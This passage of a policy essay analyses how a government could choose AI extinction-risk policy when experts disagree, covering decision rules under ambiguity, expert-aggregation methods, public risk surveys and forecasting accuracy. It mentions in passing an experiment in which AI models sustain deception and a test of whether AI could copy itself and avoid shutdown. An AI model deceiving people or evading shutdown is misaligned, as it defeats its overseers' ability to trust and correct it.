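Both rules ignore how believable each estimate is, but Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer one that takes this into account. The decision-maker weights each probability by how believable it is, calculates each option's expected value under each probability, and then averages those values, counting bad ones more heavily than the weights alone would.

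Suppose the minister gives a 90% weight to 0.1% and a 10% weight to 25%. Her average risk is 2.6%, so if she maximised expected value, she would proceed. But suppose she dislikes large shortfalls and judges each option by the square of its distance from 100. Proceeding falls short by 0.1 points on the low estimate and by 25 on the high one, so its weighted average squared shortfall is 62.5. Restricting always falls short by 5, which gives 25, so she now prefers to restrict AI.

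Without the squaring, she would restrict AI only if her weight on the 25% estimate was above about 20%, whereas with it 4% is enough. If she cubed the shortfalls instead, 0.8% would be enough, and as her aversion grew without limit she would eventually follow maximin. Klibanoff and colleagues see an advantage in separating her beliefs (the weights) from her attitude to uncertainty (the curve). Two ministers could then discover that they agree about the evidence and differ only in caution.

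The rule still faces the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised. Anyone who can supply the weights has already worked out a single probability (2.6% in this case), and must justify both the weights and the choice to square the shortfalls. Citizens who object to the experts' 3% may object to those too.

### When restriction is dangerous too

We have assumed so far that restricting AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase the risk, and Bostrom has the same worry about badly designed pauses.

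Suppose the restriction's own risk of catastrophe is between 0% and 25%. At 25%, restricting is worth only 71.25 (75% of 95), less than the 75 that proceeding is worth at its worst, so maximin now recommends proceeding. The maximum regret from restricting rises to 28.65, above the 20 for proceeding. The smooth rule also switches to proceeding if she gives 10% weight to the restriction carrying a 25% risk and 90% to its being safe.

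| Rule | Upper limit of AI risk above which she restricts | Choice if AI risk is 0.1–25% | Choice if restriction also has a risk of 0–25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with a 10% weight on the upper limit | 49% | Proceed | Proceed |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, same weights | 16% | Restrict | Proceed |
| Minimax regret | 9.9% | Restrict | Proceed |
| Maximin expected utility | 5% | Restrict | Proceed |

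A restriction risk below 25% can also change the answer. Minimax regret and the smooth rule both switch when the upper limit of that risk reaches about 16%, and maximin switches at about 21%. Someone who wants to be cautious therefore has to compare the worst that could happen with and without the restriction, rather than simply restrict the new technology, but the headline surveys included no question about how dangerous a restriction might be.

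### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

All these rules take the range as given. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wants to change what policymakers ask experts for. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will land upwards, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the faces. Probability handles randomness well, but he argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance. An experiment may show that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time, but experts still don't know how society would respond.

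He illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. How likely is a star? You could give any of three answers:

- The belief is 1/6, because you know of only one star. Belief measures the evidence in favour.
- The plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces definitely have no star. Plausibility is whatever the evidence against leaves open.
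- The probability is 1/3, if you assume that the unseen faces are like the ones you have seen.

Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, he leaves out the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

An expert who says "25%" about AI catastrophe might mean several things. If she means [0.25, 0.75, 0], she knows everything relevant, and only chance will decide between catastrophe and survival. If she means [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], she has almost no evidence either way, and the little she has is three to one against catastrophe. The probability is 25% in both cases, but the plausibility is 25% in the first and 99.7% in the second. If she means [0.25, 0, 0.75], 25% is her belief. She has some evidence for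 a catastrophe and none against it, and is using the language of probability loosely.

Lohn's formula would give a probability of 100% for that last judgement, which suggests that the formula doesn't work well when ignorance is high. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would be just as defensible, and would give 62.5% for this judgement and about 50% for the expert with almost no evidence. Converting ignorance into a probability always requires such an assumption, which is partly Lohn's point.

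The method can also show what people disagree about. Lohn points out that the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% could come from the same belief in catastrophe, for example if the sceptics' judgement were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have equally little evidence for a catastrophe, but the sceptics would think they had good evidence against one. The actual groups probably disagreed about the evidence both for and against. The concerned group cited cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

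### Combining experts who conflict

Lohn uses two courtroom witnesses to introduce his method for combining expert opinions. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Her testimony supports an 80% belief in his guilt but not a 20% belief in his innocence, since he could be guilty even if she is unreliable. If Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses someone else, the two witnesses can't both be right. The evidence against Mustard is then the 80% chance that Peacock is reliable multiplied by the 25% chance that Scarlett isn't, or 20%, before the jury decides how to handle the conflict.

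The same arithmetic works for AI experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, while another is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain of none. Multiplying their matching figures gives 0.03 for a catastrophe (0.15 × 0.20) and 0.68 against (0.85 × 0.80). The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales the other two figures to sum to 1, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

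The experts don't conflict at all if their remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance rather than evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn also considers a middle case in which an analyst thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

| What the experts' 15% and 20% leave over | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
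| Evidence against, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Mostly ignorance, Dempster's rule | 7.8% | 58% |
| Mostly ignorance, Yager's rule | 7.6% | 59% |

All five rows start from the same two percentages, but the combined belief varies about tenfold. This is mainly because the rows make different assumptions about what the experts meant by the rest of their answers, and the surveys didn't include a question about this.

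The choice of rule also matters a great deal when experts disagree more sharply. If we apply the method to the 0.1% and 25% estimates and assume neither group is ignorant of anything, Dempster's rule gives a probability of 0.03%. This is lower than even the sceptics' estimate because the rule treats the two groups' views as independent evidence against a catastrophe. Yager's rule also gives a belief of about 0.03%, but a plausibility of 25%. Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that no rule is always best. For experts who have read the same articles, he recommends a version of logarithmic pooling, which is closer to an average.

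### What the minister could do with the answers

Lohn suggests that policymakers still ask for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The answers could change what she does next. If the experts say [0.25, 0.75, 0], more research won't help, and she has to decide whether a 25% risk is acceptable. If they say [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it would make sense to fund research before doing anything expensive, if there is time. If two groups disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe, she could ask them to examine that evidence together.

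She would be unwise to use plausibility as the upper limit in a maximin calculation. The second judgement has a plausibility of 99.7%, so under maximin she would give up almost everything to avoid a catastrophe for which there is hardly any evidence. Lohn himself expects ignorance about AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that could motivate more aggressive policy. But any claim that nobody has evidence against is highly plausible in this sense, possibly including Narayanan and Kapoor's aliens.

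He also concedes that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to put numbers on the unknowable. Experts might answer his questions less accurately than the usual one because they have less practice with them. His proposal would tell the minister more about what the experts think they know, but it wouldn't meet the demand for an estimate that citizens can check.

### Policies for the whole range

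She may not need such an estimate if she can find a policy that is better than the alternatives whichever figure is right. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* formalizes this test by calling it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the range. Neither restricting AI nor proceeding passes, because restricting is worse if the risk is 0.1% and proceeding is worse if it is 25%.

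Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies of this kind, which suit a range of estimates and would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. They assert that such policies exist but don't give examples, and Hickman asks what range they have in mind. Leigh offers some candidates in his Australian Treasury lecture, though not as a response to their essay. He suggests countering engineered pandemics with wastewater testing for new pathogens, rapid diagnosis, and vaccine methods that scientists can quickly adapt, all of which would also be useful in a natural pandemic. For AI, he suggests research on making systems safe and understandable, tests of their abilities, and continuous monitoring. Companies and their customers would have some use for these even if extinction were impossible.

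Suppose such a package brings ordinary benefits slightly greater than its cost, so that a future without a catastrophe is worth 100.1 instead of 100, and that it also removes a tenth of the AI risk. The package is then better than simply proceeding, whichever estimate of the risk is used, so the minister can adopt it without deciding whose estimate is right. If the risk is 0.1%, the package raises her score from 99.9 to 100.01, and if the risk is 25%, from 75 to 77.6.

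But if the concerned group is right, 77.6 is a poor result, because restricting AI would have given her 95. The package would have to remove about four-fifths of the risk to do as well. The main objection to choosing policies that everyone can accept is that they tend to be measures worth taking anyway, while a serious danger may require a measure that is worthwhile only if the danger is real. Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible rules out such measures in advance, and in effect lets the sceptics' estimate determine the choice.

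Robust decision-making, a method for planning under deep uncertainty, tries to deal with this by testing a policy in many simulated futures. Planners find the conditions in which the policy does badly and revise it to cope with them. They usually accept a policy that is slightly worse than the best one in most futures if it avoids disaster in the rest. The minister's package does badly when the risk is high, so planners might proceed with it for now but add a trigger that restricts AI if certain warning signs appear.

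Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and a trigger would help with that. They also think forecasters can usefully predict AI's abilities and its effects on jobs or military spending, because others can later check those predictions. But choosing the right sign is difficult. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast and thought it meant little for policy. A trigger based on exam results could go off long before AI was dangerous.

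The trigger could also go off too late. To do as well as restricting AI immediately when the risk is 25%, a trigger that never gives a false alarm would have to catch about 84% of coming catastrophes in time. Nobody has the data to say whether any warning sign is that reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.

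## Whether policy should follow the experts or the public

The finance minister might let voters' beliefs decide her AI policy, since they will pay for it and live with the results. Economists have argued about whether policy should follow the public's beliefs since Portney's *Trouble in Happyville* (1992) posed a puzzle about drinking water.

Happyville has 1,000 adults and an above-average cancer rate. All of them suspect a natural substance in the water supply, and each would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The town's director of environmental protection asks the world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for an anti-cancer campaign group, to test the substance. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses than the residents get. They can't prove it is harmless, but each would stake their professional reputation on it. The director has explained this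 to the residents many times, but they distrust government officials and are still frightened.

Portney asked his readers how much the town would gain each year from cleaning the water. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people are willing to pay for it, which gives $1 million. But the residents want to avoid cancers that, as far as anyone can tell, the water doesn't cause, so the answer could also be zero.

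### The case for the experts

The main argument for spending nothing is that the money could save lives elsewhere. If the town could prevent one death a year by spending $1 million on safer roads, spending that money on cleaning harmless water instead would result in one more death a year. Fraiberg and Trebilcock, in *Risk Regulation*, note that the cost per life saved varies dramatically from one health or safety rule to another. They blame a political process that makes too little use of scientific risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis.

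*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes how, in the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' worries with the public's. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the experts did not rank at all. The public was least concerned about indoor air pollution and radon, which the experts rated as high risks. The agency noticed that its spending seemed to follow the public's worries.

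The legal scholar Sunstein thinks governments should generally follow the science, because many public fears rest on factual mistakes. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. In studies by the psychologist Paul Slovic, participants overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide and underestimated deaths from strokes, asthma and diabetes. Death tolls are matters of fact, so differences in values can't explain these errors.

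The same habit could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI. Films supply plenty of vivid examples of machines turning on humanity. But nobody has lived through such an event, and Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently.

### The case for the public

The simplest argument for $1 million is that the money belongs to the residents. Adults buy many things that experts consider worthless, and a town that unanimously pays to filter its own water does little harm to anyone else.

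In a second question, Portney supposes that a factory had put the substance in the water and someone had sued it. Would a reader who accepted $1 million as the benefit also make the factory pay $1 million a year in damages for a harm that ten experts couldn't find? That is much harder to accept, because somebody else would be paying for the residents' fear. An AI safety programme that taxpayers willingly fund resembles the original case, but a ban on new AI models is closer to the lawsuit, because much of the burden would fall on developers and on patients whom those models might have helped.

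Fear is also harmful in itself. *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (Johansson-Stenman, 2008) models people's wellbeing as depending on both the risk they face and the risk they think they face. Suppose that, of the $1,000 each Happyville resident would pay, $100 is for peace of mind and $900 is to avoid cancer. Cleaning the water would prevent no cancer but would relieve the residents' fear, so it is worth $100,000 a year to the town. A director who counted only the residents' wellbeing would build a treatment plant that cost $50,000 a year but not one that cost $300,000.

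This approach requires some paternalism because it puts people's expected welfare ahead of their preferences, as Johansson-Stenman's earlier paper *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* acknowledges. It could also justify deceiving them. If only the fear mattered, a cheap filter that did nothing would be as good as a real one for as long as people believed it worked.

For AI, relief from fear could justify only a modest budget. If five million people in a country of 50 million would each pay $20 a year to stop worrying about AI, relieving their fear would be worth $100 million a year. That would pay for a good deal of research, but not for the $50 billion programme in the earlier example. The programme would also have to reassure people, and announcing a large government campaign against extinction might frighten them more.

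The public may also care about factors that a count of expected deaths leaves out. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) found that experts' rankings of risk closely followed yearly deaths, while lay people also considered how much they dreaded a hazard, whether they could control it, and whether the people exposed to it were the ones who benefited. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but experts ranked it twentieth.

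Joe Biden, then a senator, defended the public's judgment of risk at a confirmation hearing in 1994. He said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors did but still feared the reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their minds.

AI has many of the features that Slovic's respondents disliked. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes it as a typical example of a new technology that people feel unable to control. It also looks unfair. In the Queensland and MIT study, *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence*, experts judged AI users and other affected people most vulnerable to its risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them.

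Sunstein doubts that lay people have what Slovic calls a "rival rationality", and thinks Slovic's own results mostly show people making mistakes. The two views can be reconciled if the minister takes the probability of a disaster from experts and asks the public how bad it would be. If citizens want a death caused by AI to count twice as much as a death on the roads, she can double the value of preventing it. On the superforecasters' estimate, the programme that cut AI extinction risk by a tenth would then be worth $380 billion instead of $190 billion. If it cost $500 billion, it would still cost more than it was worth, so she would still need to know which forecasters to believe.

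### How people react to regulation

Even a regulator who ignores the public's beliefs when measuring wellbeing has to predict how those beliefs will affect what people do. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare a populist director, who maximises wellbeing according to the citizens' beliefs, with a paternalistic one, who uses his own. The populist invests in cleaning the water the citizens fear, and the paternalist may do so too, because frightened citizens change their behaviour.

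Suppose a resident's first litre of tap water each month is worth $1 to her, and each further litre is worth one cent less, so the hundredth is worth almost nothing. Suppose also that the water is slightly contaminated, and each litre does 20 cents of harm. If she knows this, she will stop at 80 litres. If she thinks the harm is 40 cents, she will stop at 60 and miss 20 litres that were worth drinking. If she thinks the water is harmless, she will drink 100 litres, and the last 20 will do her more harm than good. Either mistake costs her about $2 a month.

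Cleaning the water removes the harm and makes both mistakes irrelevant. The table shows how much each director thinks it is worth.

| What residents think each litre costs them in harm | Monthly value per resident, by residents' beliefs | Monthly value per resident, by the true harm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents (too worried) | $32 | $20 |
| 20 cents (correct) | $18 | $18 |
| Nothing (not worried enough) | $0 | $20 |

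If a treatment plant costs $19 a month per resident, the paternalist should build it only if the residents are wrong about the water, whether they are too worried or not worried enough. The populist would build it only if they are too worried. In Portney's version, where the water is harmless, the paternalist would still value cleaning it at $8 a month for each worried resident, because that resident would go back to drinking 40 litres that were safe all along.

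The working paper *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* makes the more general point that, in many situations, the change in the best policy depends on how far the citizens' beliefs are from the regulator's, not on which of them thinks the risk is higher.

This isn't true of every reaction. The example assumes that residents will trust the treated water, but people who distrust their officials may well not. People may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) argue in *Beneficial safety decreases* that when biases lead people to take bigger risks than they intend, a regulator can sometimes help them by making their surroundings seem less safe.

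The argument applies only partly to extinction. A resident of Happyville can protect herself by drinking less tap water, but nobody can avoid an AI catastrophe by refusing to use a chatbot. The developers' reactions matter most. If they underestimate the danger, they will take risks that the minister thinks are too high, and she has a reason to regulate them more strictly than she would if they agreed with her. If she overestimates the danger, the same reasoning will lead her to overregulate.

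### When the experts disagree

Portney made his puzzle hard by making the experts unanimous. Even the assessors from the campaign group agreed that the water was safe. Suppose instead that two of the ten experts thought the water caused cancer. The residents' fear would no longer be an obvious mistake, and a director who overruled them would have to explain why he trusted the other eight.

AI is more like this second Happyville. The minister can't simply follow the experts, because superforecasters, AI experts and safety leaders give such different estimates. The people who campaign about the risk also give the highest estimates, so she lacks the agreement across interests that made Portney's ten assessors convincing. Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ*, treat such disagreement as a basic feature of a risk that policy has to take into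 account, rather than a misunderstanding that officials can expect to clear up.

Disagreement among experts weakens the case for overruling the public, but it doesn't make the public's probability estimate more reliable, since that estimate depends heavily on how pollsters ask for it. In an earlier Australian survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, about a third of respondents thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, but that phrase is hard to convert into a probability. A minister who used such answers to choose between conflicting expert estimates would be basing the decision mostly on how the pollster asked the question.

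Citizens can set a limit on acceptable risk, and give or refuse consent to a particular policy, without forecasting anything. A passenger who doesn't know how often aircraft engines fail can still insist that flying be safer than driving, and can refuse to board.

Consent must also come from the people who bear the risk, as Häggström argued against Bostrom. In Happyville, everyone who drinks the water votes on it. An Australian majority could consent to an Australian tax, but not to a risk of extinction for everyone else.

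### Asking Australians for a limit

In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians about the risks of AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He says that aviation causes about 150 deaths a year and that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky according to expert forecasts, which he compares to five Dreamliners crashing every day. Based on the AI experts' figures, AI is 30,000 times as risky as aviation.

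His article doesn't show the calculation, but the medians from the 2022 tournament come close to both numbers. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Subtracting that from their figure for any global catastrophe leaves 1.75% for one that humanity survives. If extinction kills eight billion people and a lesser catastrophe kills 800 million, the expected toll is about 44 million deaths, or roughly 590,000 a year over 75 years. That is a little under 4,000 times 150. The AI experts' medians give about 28,000 times 150.

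The arithmetic is reasonable, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, 150 deaths is low for a recent year. Learmount (2026), in *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*, counts 420 deaths in 11 fatal airline accidents in 2025, which would reduce the 4,000 to about 1,400. Second, Noetel attributes the whole range of forecasts, from 2% to 12%, to people with proven records in prediction tournaments, but the 12% matches the median of the AI experts, not the superforecasters' median of 2%.

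A bigger problem is that this test compares a count of aviation deaths with a forecast of AI deaths. The 590,000 figure is an average over possible futures, in most of which AI causes no deaths. If the true chance of extinction is 1 in 30 million and lesser catastrophes are equally unlikely, AI would cause about four deaths a year on average and would easily pass the aviation test. Even if the public chooses the limit, it still has to be compared with someone's estimate of the risk.

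It is unclear what the 94% had in mind. Someone who expects "AI systems" to be as safe as aircraft may be thinking of a self-driving car or a medical chatbot rather than a small chance that everyone dies. Almost anyone will also ask for high safety standards when they seem to have no downside.

Respondents were still cautious when other questions in the survey involved a trade-off. Noetel reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and most would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

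Those answers are a problem for Bostrom's case for an early launch, since his model recommends a delay of less than a year at a starting risk of 5%. They also give some support to Häggström's guess that people would refuse even a 1% risk, because half of these respondents did. Bostrom could reply that the respondents hadn't thought about how many people would die of other causes during a ten-year delay. That may be so, but it is a reason to explain the trade-off to citizens and ask them again, and it doesn't entitle a company to assume that they would agree.

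The survey also suggests that few people trust the technology companies that would have to prove AI safe, since only 23% of respondents trusted them to ensure that it was. When they had to choose, 74% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. About nine in ten said that measures such as mandatory safety tests, independent audits and whistleblower protections would increase their trust.

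### Proving that AI is within the limit

Several proposals would turn such a limit into a rule. The government would set the highest tolerable chance of a catastrophe, and a developer would have to show that its system's risk was below that limit. Engineers already do something similar for nuclear power stations and aircraft. They list the ways a disaster could happen, estimate how likely and severe each is, record the evidence, and add up the results.

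A risk limit is attractive because elected politicians decide how much risk is acceptable, and people who understand the system estimate how much there is. It also moves the burden of proof to the developer, who needs evidence of safety before proceeding, whereas under an ordinary cost-benefit test a minister needs evidence of danger before restricting AI.

The limit might not settle the dispute between forecasters, though. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, holds that an industrial hazard should expose a member of the public to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. If the risk is constant, the AI experts' 3% by 2100 is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which would exceed that limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which would fall within it, although British operators must also reduce such risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

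The aviation standard is so strict that it hardly matters whether policy follows the experts or the public. Keeping AI deaths to an average of 150 a year worldwide would require the chance of extinction by 2100 to be at most about 1 in 700,000, even if AI caused no other deaths. Both groups' median estimates are thousands of times higher.

Airlines can show that they meet a strict safety standard because people take billions of flights a year and investigators can count the deaths. AI developers can't do this for extinction risk, because they would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000.

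A developer would therefore have to rely on a calculation, which might be wrong. Suppose its engineers put the yearly risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something and the risk is really 1%. The overall risk is then slightly above 1 in 10,000 (1% of 1%, plus almost one in a million), so AI just fails the British test, and nearly all the risk comes from the possible mistake. More careful engineering would hardly lower the overall risk unless the engineers could also show that their method was more than 99% reliable, which no one can currently do for AI.

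A strict limit amounts to a ban, at least for now, if the developer has to prove compliance, but to permission if the regulator has to prove a violation. A minister who adopts such a rule should therefore think at least as hard about who has the burden of proof as about the number. She could also set limits on abilities that people can test, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. These limits would be much easier to enforce, but someone would still have to judge how much each ability adds to the risk of catastrophe.

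### What official bodies do

Official bodies mostly avoid choosing between the estimates. The *International AI safety report 2026*, written by independent experts, summarises the scientific evidence for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes researchers' disagreement about the possibility that people lose control of AI, without adopting a probability of its own. This keeps the report acceptable to governments with different policies, but the minister would still have to choose between the estimates after reading it.

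The UK government's National Risk Register gives probabilities for many disasters. Officials take a reasonable worst case for each one and rate its likelihood and impact, each on a five-band scale. In the 2023 edition, they left AI out of these ratings and described it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually weakens the country.

The grid wouldn't have separated the two groups' forecasts anyway. It covers at most five years, and both groups' estimates of extinction by 2030 fall in its lowest likelihood band, which contains everything below 0.2%. The highest impact band starts at about 1,000 deaths, so the grid would give extinction the same impact rating as an industrial accident that killed a few thousand people. Such a register can help officials prepare for emergencies in the next few years, but it isn't meant for deciding how much to spend on a risk that most forecasters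 expect to grow after 2030.

US agencies have more detailed instructions in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing the costs and benefits of regulations. The office revised it in 2023, but an executive order in January 2025 restored the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies base their risk estimates on the best available science and value benefits by what people are willing to pay. The minister could use the same division between experts and the public for dread. But the two parts conflict in Happyville, where what people will pay depends on a belief that contradicts the science.

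The 2003 circular calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty when a rule would have effects of more than $1 billion a year, and agencies that lack data may ask experts for probabilities. If agencies can't quantify an important benefit, they can work out how large it would have to be to justify the cost. They can also treat waiting for more research as an option. An agency could follow all of this for AI and publish a careful range of results, but an official would still have to decide which experts to ask and how much weight to give each.

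## Whose forecasts have proved accurate

Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, but participants in the 2022 tournament also answered questions about the next few years. The organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the near future well tended to hold a particular view of the distant future. By mid-2025, the correct answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

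### The tournament's first results

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between 50th and 97th place in a class of 100 pupils.

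These scores give the finance minister a reason to prefer both the superforecasters and the experts to the public on questions about the next few years, but no reason to prefer one of those two groups to the other. It is less clear whether she should also prefer them to the public on extinction, because among the tournament's participants, accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. With only 38 questions, the tournament could have missed a modest link, but for now she can't use these scores to decide whom to believe about extinction.

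A good score on these questions may also reflect a habit of expecting little to happen. Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule of "no change" would also predict human survival every year and be wrong only in the year of extinction. The dispute about AI is largely over whether it is safe to expect little change.

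The forecasters were most clearly wrong about AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
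| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the minister had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress, then by Bayes' rule she should now give the experts 79% of her trust. Treating all four results as independent would raise that to more than 98%, but the same burst of progress produced all four, so 79% is closer to the truth.

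The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

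How fast AI improves is also a separate question from how dangerous it is, since someone can expect AI to win gold medals and still expect people to control it. The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress casts doubt on their 0.38% estimate only to the extent that the estimate relied on the assumption that powerful AI would arrive late.

### Why forecasters keep underestimating AI

The mistake continued after 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations with the tournament's organisers, reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of its examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

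The post considers two explanations, both of which fit the misses so far. Forecasters may have made a single mistake, about the general speed of AI between 2022 and 2026, that affected every answer, in which case their next errors could as easily be in the other direction. Or their method may not suit the subject. Good forecasters usually find out how often something has happened before and adjust slightly for present circumstances. In AI, people may have done better by reasoning from a big idea, such as the observation that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. If the method is at fault, the minister has more reason to distrust a low extinction estimate that depends on it.

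People worried about AI have done fairly well on at least one short forecasting test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform workers at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It was too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. This is evidence against the idea that people who fear AI exaggerate everything about it, but it covers only one year and no catastrophes.

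The minister could also consult an AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the two on ordinary forecasting questions. But AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. Staff at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a model to assume rapid progress doesn't solve the problem, because the model then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

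### A debate that moved almost nobody

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't properly heard each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute tested this in April and May 2023 by comparing a worried group with a sceptical one. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

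Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of the concerned group's shift. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the response of policymakers and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

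By the end, each side could list most of the other's best arguments. The sceptics mainly argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group replied that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, but a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left this reply out when they summarised the other side.

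Suppose there are five safeguards, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if all five must fail, but 41% if one failure is enough. Two people could therefore agree on each safeguard's chance of failing and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe as much as the sceptics and the concerned group do.

The participants and organisers also suggested about 250 questions that would have answers by 2030 and might narrow the gap. The best shared question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. For a typical pair, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

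Much of this apparent stubbornness is arithmetic. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to any discovery that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised her estimate to 1% if METR had reached that conclusion, but she thought there was only a 1% chance that it would.

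Most of the other questions mattered to one side only. If most people who had studied the problem agreed on a theoretical way to make AI pursue human goals, the median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't have changed theirs. Each side would learn most if people like them changed their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster reached at least 5% by 2030, and the concerned group would lower theirs to 6% if three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in those people's reasoning than a wish to conform.

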